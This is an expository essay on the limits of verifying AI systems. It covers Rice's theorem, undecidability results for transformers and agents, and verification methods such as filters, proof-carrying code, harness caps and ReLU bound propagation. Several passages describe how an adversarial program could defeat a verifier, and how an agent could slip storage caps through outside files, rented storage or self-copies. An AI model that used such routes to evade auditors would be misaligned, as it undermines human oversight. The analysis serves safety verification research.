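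Real hardware encodes every weight and token as a whole number, and each step of a run adds, multiplies or compares particular numbers. Robinson arithmetic proves every correct equation between particular numbers, such as 2 × 3 = 6, so it can prove what the model outputs on a particular prompt by following the calculation step by step. For any particular limit, it also proves which numbers fall below it, for example that any number below 3 is 0, 1 or 2. This lets it replace a claim about every prompt up to a given length with a finite list of claims about particular prompts. It can therefore prove the claim if it is true, and refute it from a single bad prompt if it is false. The same holds for the claim that a model that picks tokens at random prints the key with probability below some number, because that probability is a finite sum.

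Gödel's theorems therefore do not make a fact of this kind unprovable, but its proof may be extremely long. Consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof in ZFC of fewer than n symbols", for a fixed n. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and ZFC could refute it by checking that proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the sentence is therefore true. ZFC can prove it by checking every string of fewer than n symbols, but any proof has at least n symbols. Adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent makes a much shorter proof available. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs enormously.

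The auditor of a language model knows that a proof exists, one way or the other, but can never finish writing it out by doing the calculation prompt by prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked 10^40 prompts a second since the Big Bang, less than 10^18 seconds ago, they would have covered fewer than 10^138 prompts.

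A large number of cases defeats only methods that check the cases one at a time. An article in Scientific American treats scale as a reason to give up on alignment altogether, calling it "a fool's errand" and using chess as an illustration. Chess has far too many positions for any computer to list, yet a programmer can guarantee that a chess program never makes an illegal move by having it choose only from a list of the legal ones. The proof is short and covers every position. Whether a trained network has a proof this short depends on the network and the property, and the number of inputs does not determine it.

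### Building systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability argument but take it as a reason to build systems differently. They distinguish outer alignment (stating correctly what we want) from inner alignment (the system doing what we want). To focus on inner alignment, they assume a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input.

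No verifier can decide for every system whether it is aligned in this sense, because an adversarial system could run the verifier on its own code and then act so that the verdict is wrong, as the programs that defeat Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers do. Melo and colleagues note that this result is essentially a restatement of Rice's theorem and stress that it concerns arbitrary systems. A developer can instead start from components already proved to have the property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them are aligned by construction.

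Their simplest example is a network that takes a picture and outputs its confidence that the picture shows a cat. The training labels are all 0 or 1, but the trained network might still output 1.3 for an unusual picture. If the developer adds a final step that changes any output below 0 to 0 and any output above 1 to 1, the output is between 0 and 1 for every possible picture, so nobody has to test pictures to confirm the range.

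The same idea works for any judge. The system computes an output and the judge checks it. If the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a fallback output that the judge is known to accept. The drawbacks are that the judge has to run every time and the fallback may be useless to the user. Melo and colleagues propose this method for any model that is sure to halt, but it applies more widely than they suggest. It works for inputs of any length, and the model need not halt if the only requirement is that the system never release an unacceptable output, because a model that runs forever releases nothing.

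The filter needs a judge that always gives an answer, which is a demanding requirement. If the system writes computer programs, for instance, and the judge must approve only harmless ones, Rice's theorem implies that the judge will also have to reject some harmless ones. Melo and colleagues concede that in practice the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Melo and colleagues also propose that every system should be certain to halt. A feed-forward network always does, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation. If every input is L bits long, an auditor can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result, so alignment is decidable, though Melo and colleagues call this intractable. A system with loops may never halt, for example a language model that writes until it happens to produce a stop marker. The simplest remedy is a counter that stops the system after a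 set number of steps. Another is a parameter inside the model that gradually drives it into a final state it cannot leave, which they compare to biological ageing.

A further suggestion is to give the system a utility function equal to its reward minus a penalty that grows with time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter, which stops the system whatever it has learned, because the penalty stops only a system that maximises the stated utility. Whether a trained system pursues its stated objective is the problem of inner alignment, which the proposal was supposed to help solve.

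Melo and colleagues want the limits to be practical and suggest a scale of about 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. Even with 2^80 runs, an auditor could test a language model on every prompt of five tokens but not every prompt of six, because each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits.

### A program that always halts and may still misbehave

According to Melo and colleagues, once we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other non-trivial properties. This is true when the inputs have a fixed size, but false when they can be any size. With a fixed size, there are finitely many runs and each one ends, so the auditor can go through them all, even without knowing beforehand how long they will take.

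Consider a program that takes a whole number n, at least 2, and searches the pairs of numbers that add up to 2n for one in which both numbers are prime. If it finds such a pair, it prints a full stop. Otherwise, it prints the signing key. It tries at most n pairs, so it always halts, and anyone can work out a time limit for each n in advance. It prints the key for some n if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program searches all the even numbers in one endless run. This program is just as hard to audit, even though every run ends.

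Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742 and was still open in early December 2026. In September, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker result: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so the conjecture implies this result. The converse does not follow, because numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) also have an odd number of prime factors. On 3 December, 新智元's *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026) described a plan by Chinese volunteers to organise AI agents on thousands of computers to work on the conjecture itself.

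Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. An auditor who knows that n will never exceed 2 × 10^18 can therefore certify the program. Without a limit on n, knowing that the program always halts does not help the auditor certify it.

This single program shows only that the question can be hard, since someone may yet settle the conjecture. To show undecidability, we need infinitely many programs, such as the always-halting ones built from Rice's argument. A guarantee that programs halt therefore makes their behaviour decidable only if their inputs are also limited.

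### Whether human auditors can see what machines cannot

Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue that human reasoning goes beyond anything a machine can do. If they were right, human auditors would have a permanent advantage over automated ones. J. R. Lucas made the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic corresponds to a mechanically checkable theory. If that theory is consistent, we can construct a Gödel sentence, which is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. The machine can never prove this sentence, so the sentence is true, and a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is. Since this works for any such machine, Lucas concluded that the human mind is not a machine.

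Hilary Putnam had already identified the gap in this reasoning in 1960. The person can prove that if the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the theory can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must know that the theory is consistent, and there is no reason to think anyone could know this about a theory that describes a very complicated machine. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could establish at most that a person who is a machine cannot know which machine they are. Penrose's later version assumes that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be sound, and David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine.

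An auditor convinced that ZFC is consistent can certify that the 1,919-state machine never stops, and so can a program that has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom. Both rely on the same assumption, and being human does not justify it. A person who applies fixed rules to every program is carrying out an algorithm, so Rice's theorem limits that person as much as it limits software.

### Whether a verifier must be bigger than what it verifies

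One objection to using Rice's theorem is that real computers have finite memory. Melo and colleagues answer that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which a still larger one would have to check, so there would always be a computer nobody had checked.

This is partly true. The adversary in the proof contains the verifier's code, so no verifier can be right about every program large enough to contain and run it. But the verifier need not be much larger than the system. Suppose a program has m bits of memory and the auditor wants to know whether it ever opens the safe from a given starting point. The auditor can find out by running it for 2^m steps. This requires m bits for the program's memory and about m more for a step counter, so a computer with slightly more than twice the program's memory is enough. Checking every input of L bits requires only another L bits to track the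 inputs. The obstacle is the time needed to run 2^m steps.

A verifier can be far smaller than the system it audits if somebody else supplies the proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks, and other mathematicians had independently run it through several checking programs. The core of such a program is only some thousands of lines long, far smaller than the proof or Claude. These checks established nothing about Claude's own behaviour, but a checker would treat a proof that an AI system has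 some property in the same way.

### Old theorems as news

In autumn 2026 some news sites presented these limits as new reasons to doubt that AI can be safe. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) reported that, because of the halting problem and Rice's theorem, nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety in all conditions. This is true if the checker must handle every other AI, but a checker for one suitably built AI is possible.

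Another article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, credits a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* with proving that completely safe AI is impossible, but doesn't give the study's title or authors. The study is probably Rice's 1953 paper, which appeared in that journal. The article correctly describes Rice's theorem as a limit on programs that analyse arbitrary code, then concludes that nobody can prove that AI will always behave safely. The first of the four questions shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

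The article's other argument is that some checks would take too long. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits a set of cities and returns to the start. The article counts 2.4 quintillion possible orders for 20 cities and gives 77 years as the time needed to try them all, rising to 8.4 quadrillion years for 30 cities. These times assume a computer that tries a billion orders per second. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method, which stores the best partial routes and needs roughly n² × 2^n steps for n cities. For 30 cities that is about 10^12 steps, or a quarter of an hour at the same speed. The number of possibilities therefore determines how long it takes to try them all, but a better method may be vastly faster. The article also claims that checking six safety parameters with ten settings each needs colossal computing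 power. That makes a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can go through quickly unless each one takes a long time to test.

### What Rice's theorem does forbid

If safety is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, Rice's theorem limits what an auditor can certify. An auditor that takes any program as input, always gives a verdict and never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones, answering "no" or "don't know" instead. There must be infinitely many of these safe programs, because a finite number could be given to the auditor as a list of exceptions, and it would then be right about every program, which the theorem rules out.

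How much developers lose by this depends on the property. For the signing key, an auditor could certify only programs that pass all their output through a standard filter, which replaces the key with a full stop. The auditor recognises the filter from the text of the program, so it always reaches a verdict and never certifies a program that prints the key. It refuses every safe program without the filter, but adding the filter to a safe program does not change what the program does, so developers can still get a program with any safe behaviour certified. For confidentiality, the auditor can similarly require a wrapper that always runs the program as if the secret bit were 0.

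No required form can do the same for programs that must answer every request. Suppose the answers are numbers and the auditor certifies only programs that always answer. We can list the certified programs and write a new program that handles request n by running the nth certified program on request n and adding 1 to its answer. The new program answers every request, but it differs from the nth certified program on request n, so it matches none of them. The auditor therefore excludes a useful behaviour, however the developer writes the code.

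A reply in the forum thread cites Coq and Idris, programming languages whose type checkers can establish, before a program runs, that it will halt. (Idris requires this guarantee only when the programmer asks for it.) But a language in which every program halts cannot express every function that some always-halting program computes.

An auditor can also make the developer responsible for finding the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run code from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy and the logic in which proofs must be written. The developer submits the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. For each loop, the developer also states a fact that stays true on every pass, because finding such facts is often the hardest part of the proof to automate.

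The owner's software computes a formula from the submitted code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The software then checks that the proof proves exactly that formula, so the owner does not have to trust the developer. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the owner refuses it unless the proof still passes the check, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy.

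Checking a proof always ends, so the owner can accept or reject every submission. Some safe programs still fail because their developers cannot find a proof or because none exists in the chosen logic. The developer of the Goldbach program would have to either prove the conjecture or add the filter, which makes safety easy to prove.

The developer of ordinary software often knows why the program works and can turn those reasons into a proof. The developer of a neural network usually has no such reasons, because training determined the weights. It is much easier to prove something about a filter that a programmer has written around the network than about the network itself.

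## Whether deployed language models and agents count as finite

Those who think nobody can certify AI systems in general and their critics disagree first about whether a deployed language model counts as finite. The network itself is finite, but a model can write text for itself to read. An agent, which is a model that software calls repeatedly and gives files and tools, can keep notes of any length.

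Theorists have proved that transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, can run any program under some assumptions and can't under others. The assumptions differ in how much text the network can take in, how many bits it uses for each number, and what it can store between steps.

### Attention, precision and context

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, usually adds numbers that encode the token's position, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Unlike a plain feed-forward network, it has attention, which brings information from one position to another. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position it may draw on, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the numbers at those positions using these shares. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The trained weights are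 the same for every position, so the calculation is defined for a text of ten tokens or ten million.

Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives each position a share of the attention proportional to e raised to its score, so every position gets a share above zero. Proofs often use hard attention instead, which gives all the attention to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, one version of hard attention splits the attention equally among them, and another gives it all to the first or the last of them.

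Computers store each value with a fixed number of bits, often 16, which allows 65,536 different values. Many proofs instead let the number of bits grow with the length of the text. Under "log precision", it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that length, which is about enough to give every position its own number. A deployed model also has a fixed context window, the largest number of tokens it can use at once, while many proofs assume that any text fits.

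### Looking for an input that triggers an output

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a simple version of the auditor's question. A transformer encoder reads a whole text once and returns a single number, as a spam filter might. The satisfiability problem is to decide, for any given encoder, whether at least one text makes it return 1. Many audit questions contain this problem, such as whether a network that checks the format of messages ever accepts one in which a key lacks its value. If no procedure decides satisfiability, none decides those questions either.

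No procedure does this if texts can have any length and the network calculates exactly. The proof uses a finite set of square tile types, with rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie above each other. The task is to build a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, beginning and ending with prescribed tiles. The rows can represent a Turing machine's tape at successive moments, with one more cell available at each step, and the rules can force each row to follow from the one before. We can choose the tiles so that a complete staircase exists exactly when the machine halts, so no procedure can decide, for every set of tiles, whether a staircase exists.

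Writing out the rows in order, with one token per tile, turns a staircase into a text. For each set of tiles, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange constructed a four-layer encoder that returns 1 only for texts describing a valid staircase. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text. The third uses attention to fetch the neighbouring tiles. For a tile in row i, counting from 0, the tile above is i + 1 places later in the text. Small ReLU networks check each pair of neighbours against the rules, and the fourth layer combines the results. The encoder is satisfiable exactly when a valid staircase exists. It always answers after four layers, so the undecidability comes entirely from the unlimited length of the text. The problem remains undecidable at log precision, because the numbers in the calculation grow slowly enough for that many bits to hold them exactly.

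This proof needs hard attention and leaves open whether satisfiability is also undecidable with softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) then proved it undecidable for a much simpler network with softmax, two attention layers and no positional information. The proof relies on a theorem, which Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, that no procedure decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

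Each text represents a candidate solution to a polynomial equation. For the equation x² − 2y² = 1, x is the number of a's in the text and y is the number of b's. If the network marks every a with 1 and everything else with 0, averaging over a text of n tokens gives x/n. To multiply by y, it puts x/n at every b and 0 elsewhere, then averages again to get xy/n². By repeating these steps, a network can evaluate any polynomial and return 1 only if the equation holds, as it does for a text with three a's and two b's. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as several quadratic ones with extra unknowns. A method for deciding whether any text makes the network return 1 would therefore also decide whether the equation has a solution.

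The construction depends on exact averages. As texts get longer, x/n takes more distinct values, and the network has to distinguish them. It can do this if its precision grows with the logarithm of the text length, but not if its precision is fixed at 16 bits.

### What fixed precision restores, and what it costs

With a fixed number of bits per value, satisfiability becomes decidable even for texts of unlimited length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this by showing that if a long enough text makes the network return 1, we can cut out part of it and still get 1. This works because the encoding of positions must eventually repeat or stop changing, and the network can distinguish only a limited number of mixtures of tokens. The shortest text that makes the network return 1 is therefore at most exponentially long in the size of the network, so a procedure that tries every text up to that length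 always gives the right answer. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME for networks whose position encodings repeat regularly. If the network may encode positions in any way, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, though this proof again uses hard attention.

Checking can be harder still, because a small network can be built to accept only enormous inputs. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows this for hard attention that picks a single position. The construction starts with a counter written into the text. Suppose each block of text has a four-digit binary number, a letter and a separator, and the numbers run from 0000 to 1111. At each separator, attention finds the nearest earlier separator, and the network checks that the number has gone up by exactly one. A text passes only if it contains all 16 blocks. With N digits, a passing text needs 2^N blocks, but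 the network grows only polynomially with N.

The blocks can hold tiles in rows of 2^N, with each block's number giving the tile's column. When attention looks for the most recent tile with the same column number, it finds the neighbouring tile in the previous row. The network can therefore check a tiling that is 2^N tiles wide and has any number of rows, so it can check the complete run of a Turing machine with 2^N cells of tape. If this machine uses its cells as binary digits and counts from all zeros to all ones, the run takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and an accepted text must write out every step. With ten-digit column numbers, the machine has 1,024 cells and counts to 2^1024, or about 10^308. The network can check this run without storing a number of that size because it only compares neighbouring parts of the text.

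Deciding whether a tiling of width 2^N exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding whether such a network accepts any text (the emptiness problem) is EXPSPACE-hard. The emptiness problem is also in EXPSPACE, because any such network translates into an exponentially larger formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order such as "every b comes right after an a", and a known algorithm tests whether any text satisfies such a formula using memory polynomial in the formula's size. Deciding whether two networks accept the same texts (the equivalence problem) is EXPSPACE-complete as well. An auditor who has approved a network and wants to know whether a compressed copy behaves identically faces a problem of this kind.

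Part of this lower bound is unconditional. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably cannot be solved with polynomial memory, so every correct algorithm for emptiness needs exponential memory, and therefore at least exponential time, on some networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that the time is doubly exponential under standard assumptions. Those assumptions are unproved, and the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 showed that a widely held assumption about running times can be wrong.

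The bound also depends on how the network's attention works. If attention can look only backwards and breaks ties by picking the earliest position, it cannot find the most recent match, and the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax networks with fixed precision can describe such languages.

These results bear on how long an auditor's tests must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that, in general, there is no computable bound on how long the examples must be to guarantee that a learner that gets them right will also get all longer texts right. With such a bound, we could decide whether two transformers are equivalent by comparing them on every text up to that length, but equivalence is undecidable when precision can grow. For fixed precision, examples of exponential length are sufficient and, in the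 worst case, necessary.

### A limit on the length of the input

A deployed model will never receive a text of 10^308 tokens. If the auditor asks only about texts that fit in the context window, satisfiability is decidable for any transformer at any precision, because there are finitely many texts to try.

The complexity of this bounded problem depends on how we write the limit. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that for their hard-attention networks the problem is NP-complete if the limit is in unary, with one stroke per token, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary. The network and the texts are the same in both cases, but complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the problem's description. Making the limit a thousand times larger adds only about ten digits in binary, but requires a thousand times as many strokes in unary.

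The unary version describes a real window better, because the hardware must actually fill a window of 100,000 tokens. Whether a bad prompt fits in that window is therefore an NP question, like the earlier one about the signing key. Answering it may still take far too much computation, but the EXPSPACE result does not apply, since that result relies on inputs with no such limit.

### Writing before answering

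Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and so use their own output as memory.

Chain of thought makes transformers Turing-complete, under generous assumptions. A class of systems is Turing-complete if for every Turing machine it contains a system that computes the same function on inputs of every length. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax attention by simulating counter machines, which have a finite set of states and a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. These machines can compute everything that a Turing machine can. In the simulation, each token of the chain of thought names one move of the machine. The network finds a counter's value by adding up the effects of all the moves so far, which attention can do by averaging. For arbitrary inputs,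 the network also needs information about the distance between tokens. Jiang and colleagues showed that without this information it cannot recognise palindromes, even with a chain of thought.

The result does not describe a model on real hardware, because it assumes a context window that can hold the whole chain of thought, however long, and numerical precision that grows with the number of simulated steps. The chain can be exponentially longer than the run it simulates.

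Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of this kind are about a family of models, with a bigger model for each longer input, rather than a single model. They compare this to electronic circuits. For any program that always halts and any input length, one can build a circuit that does the program's work on inputs of that length, but this doesn't make any one circuit universal. In their survey of earlier proofs, every proof that scales the model lets the context window grow, and only two keep the number of bits per value constant. Some authors acknowledge this limitation. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), which proves that a single transformer can compute anything computable given the right prompt, lists its unlimited window as a limitation.

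*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025), one of the two proofs with constant precision, keeps the number of bits in the model fixed and lengthens only the window, adjusting the position encoding by a formula. The model uses the window as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. The paper proves that models with a window of length proportional to s solve the same problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s, provided that s is at least the length of the input. So a model with a fixed window has a fixed amount of memory.

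A model that always picks the highest-scoring token, based only on the contents of its context window, must eventually repeat itself, because the window has only finitely many possible contents. Once the same contents recur, the model repeats the same sequence of tokens forever. Viriyasuthee (2026) states more generally, in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Whether such a model ever prints a signing key is therefore decidable, even with no limit on output length.

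Fixed precision alone has a similar effect, at least for the hard-attention networks of Bergsträßer and colleagues. Each of those networks has an equivalent finite automaton, although it may need a doubly exponential number of states. The automaton can process the network's output token by token, so a longer chain of thought adds no memory beyond those states. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that no single softmax transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. In very long texts, rounding makes the position encodings repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero.

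### How much a finite model can compute

Finite models can still carry out complex computations. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) studied how big a realistic transformer must be to simulate a given Turing machine up to a fixed number of steps. Its depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the steps adds a constant amount to each. If the model periodically replaces its text with a summary, its size depends instead on the logarithm of the memory the machine uses, regardless of the number of steps. By their calculation, a standard 16-bit number format is enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

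These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore trained small transformers to solve very hard Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm. Six-layer models learned this with summaries, but without them failed once the chain of thought approached 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while using 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A larger model with summaries was trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which each take between one and nine million tokens.

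A short context window therefore limits a model's memory but not the length of its reasoning. A model that reads a few thousand tokens at a time can carry out a search of several million steps, and an auditor can learn little from tests with short outputs about where such a search will end.

### Agents with files, tools and memory

An agent is a finite model inside a program, often called a harness, that selects what the model reads next and carries out its requests. Qiao and colleagues proved that this arrangement removes the limits of the model alone. Their agent has a memory that holds text of any length, a transformer that determines whether to continue, and a transformer that computes the next change to the memory. (The same transformer can do both with different prompts.) Simple tools find the relevant piece of memory and write the result back. Each round simulates one step of a Turing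 machine. The memory grows at most in proportion to the number of steps plus the length of the input, while the transformers' size and precision stay fixed.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. They compared three language models answering in one go with the same models working in a loop, where the tools fetched numbers and stored results but did no arithmetic. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. The models still fell far short of the perfect reliability that the proof assumes. GLM4.5-air, for example, rose from 73% to 83% over the whole test. A real agent that simulates a long computation this way will eventually make a mistake.

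How much an agent can compute depends mainly on what the harness does with text that no longer fits in the context window. Viriyasuthee and Cui et al. each match common designs to classical machines, whose decidable and undecidable problems have been known for decades. The table applies those results to the signing key, for agents that always pick the highest-scoring token.

| What the harness does | Equivalent machine | Does the agent print the key on this input? | Does it print the key on some input of any length? |
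|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | At most a finite-state machine | Decidable | Decidable |
| Splits tasks into nested subtasks and returns only their results | Pushdown automaton, whose memory is a stack | Decidable | Decidable |
| Drops the oldest token for each new one and keeps the rest of the input in a queue | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
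| Lets the model read and rewrite a memory that can grow | Any Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the third design, the agent's memory never grows after the start, so each run either ends or loops forever. The input can be a complete record of a Turing machine's run, and the agent has enough memory to check it. If the agent prints the key only when the record is correct and ends with the machine halting, then deciding whether at least one input produces the key would solve the halting problem.

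A small change in how an agent generates text can remove the fixed limit on its memory. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that a model which adds exactly one token for each one it removes cannot simulate every Turing machine, but that it can if it may sometimes add two, because its queue of tokens can then grow. Their later work, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), translates a universal Turing machine into a list of text-rewriting rules, which gives a way to show that a particular language model can run it.

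None of this matters much for many commercial agents, because they can run code. Cui and colleagues note that a system that can execute Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of the model inside it. The classification in the second row of the table also matters little for agents with unlimited file storage. Viriyasuthee places ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, among the pushdown automata, but a tool that can store and return files of any length gives the agent a rewritable memory.

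### When Rice's theorem applies to an agent

Rice's theorem applies to agents with such a memory as it does to programs. Using the construction by Qiao and colleagues, a program can translate any Turing machine into an agent with the same behaviour. A procedure that decided for every agent whether it ever prints the key would therefore decide the same for every Turing machine, which Rice's theorem rules out. As with HaltHarm, the problem can be undecidable even for a single agent. If that agent can run any program it receives, no procedure can decide for every prompt whether it will print the key.

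Writers on security often leave out the conditions under which undecidability results apply. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, argues that agents with external memory and tools are Turing-complete, so predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action on an arbitrary input is "mathematically equivalent" to the halting problem. This holds if the prediction must cover every input and the agent has unlimited memory, but an auditor can still show that a particular agent never takes an action that its harness has no code to carry out.

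*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the situation more exactly. It accepts that the language model is finite and attributes the difficulty to the loop and the tools, which make the combined system "virtually unbounded". Its conclusion that safety cannot be decided, certified or enforced after the fact is too broad if "safety" includes simple rules about tools. A harness can enforce the rule "never call the payment tool" by checking each call before executing it. If the rule is that code the agent writes must be harmless when run, the harness has the same difficulty as the gatekeepers discussed earlier, and must reject some harmless code or risk letting harmful code through.

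### What a cap restores

Turing-completeness requires unbounded memory. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates the universality result for agents with external memory and explicitly requires that the memory grow with the length of the input. If the harness caps the agent's total storage, the agent has finitely many possible configurations, so its behaviour on any given input is decidable. A cap on the number of steps has the same effect, as long as each step can read and write only a limited amount.

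Trying every case remains hopeless: an agent with one gigabyte of storage has up to 2^8,000,000,000 configurations, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

A cap also has to cover everything the agent can use as memory. Many harnesses limit the number of steps in each session but keep the agent's files for the next one, so the total number of steps has no limit. An agent with a small disk can also publish notes on a website and read them later, so its storage isn't limited to that disk.

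An auditor can deal with outside storage by assuming that it could return any reply. If the agent itself has a fixed amount of storage, it is a finite-state machine that receives arbitrary inputs. It is decidable whether any sequence of replies from the outside world could lead such a machine to a forbidden action, because the auditor can enumerate every configuration it could reach. The amount of outside storage does not matter, since the analysis already allows for every possible reply. However, the auditor may reject an agent that would misbehave only after replies it will never get.

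### Which assumption fits a deployed system

A single call to a language model is finite, because the weights, numerical precision, context window and maximum reply length are all fixed before the call begins. Rice's theorem and the undecidability results for transformers therefore do not apply to questions about such calls. An auditor who fails to answer one lacks the time or a good enough method. The same is true of a long chain of thought in a fixed context window.

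Whether to treat an agent as finite depends on who controls its limits. An agent that can rent more storage or start copies of itself on other machines has no limit that an auditor can write into a specification, even though every disk is finite. A method meant to work for all such agents cannot rely on any particular bound, so for practical purposes Rice's theorem applies to it. If the harness enforces a cap that the agent cannot change, the auditor can include the cap in the property, for example that the agent never sends the key within 10,000 steps, and the question becomes decidable. The auditor must also check that the harness enforces the cap, but the harness is ordinary software, which its developers can design to be checked.

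## How exact verification of a finite network works and what it has decided

Trying every input would settle any question about a single call to a finite network, but it would take far too long. Verification tools instead reason about a whole region of inputs at once, checking whether the output stays in a safe set for every input in the region. An auditor might check whether an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value. A tool may prove that the property holds, find a counterexample, or stop without an answer.

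Most tools treat the inputs as real numbers, so even a small region contains infinitely many of them. Exact verification of a ReLU network is still possible because its units divide the region into finitely many pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show the main methods. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The units compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = h1 + h2. The claim to verify is that y is at most 2. This is true, and no smaller bound holds, because y equals 2 whenever x1 = 1.

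### Quick bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value, layer by layer. Here x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same range holds for h2, so y is at most 4. This bound is loose because h1 reaches 2 only if x2 = 1 and h2 only if x2 = −1, a conflict that the separate ranges do not capture.

Linear relaxation tracks such connections by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's input z ranges from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). This line and the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. A unit whose input cannot change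 sign needs no relaxation, because ReLU is linear over that input's range.

The bound is still too high because the triangle contains points that ReLU never produces. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both units receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, starts from the output and substitutes the lines that bound each unit backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a later version, α-CROWN, also tunes the lines that bound each unit from below. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network.

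Other tools use zonotopes, which express every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that affine layers cause no loss of accuracy in this form. All the looseness therefore comes from the non-linear layers. For the example network, a standard zonotope method puts y between −1 and 3. This upper bound is tighter than the interval method's, but the lower bound is looser, because the interval method shows that y is never negative.

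All of these methods are sound but incomplete. For example, an upper bound of 3 on y neither proves nor refutes the claim that y is at most 2.

### Splitting into cases

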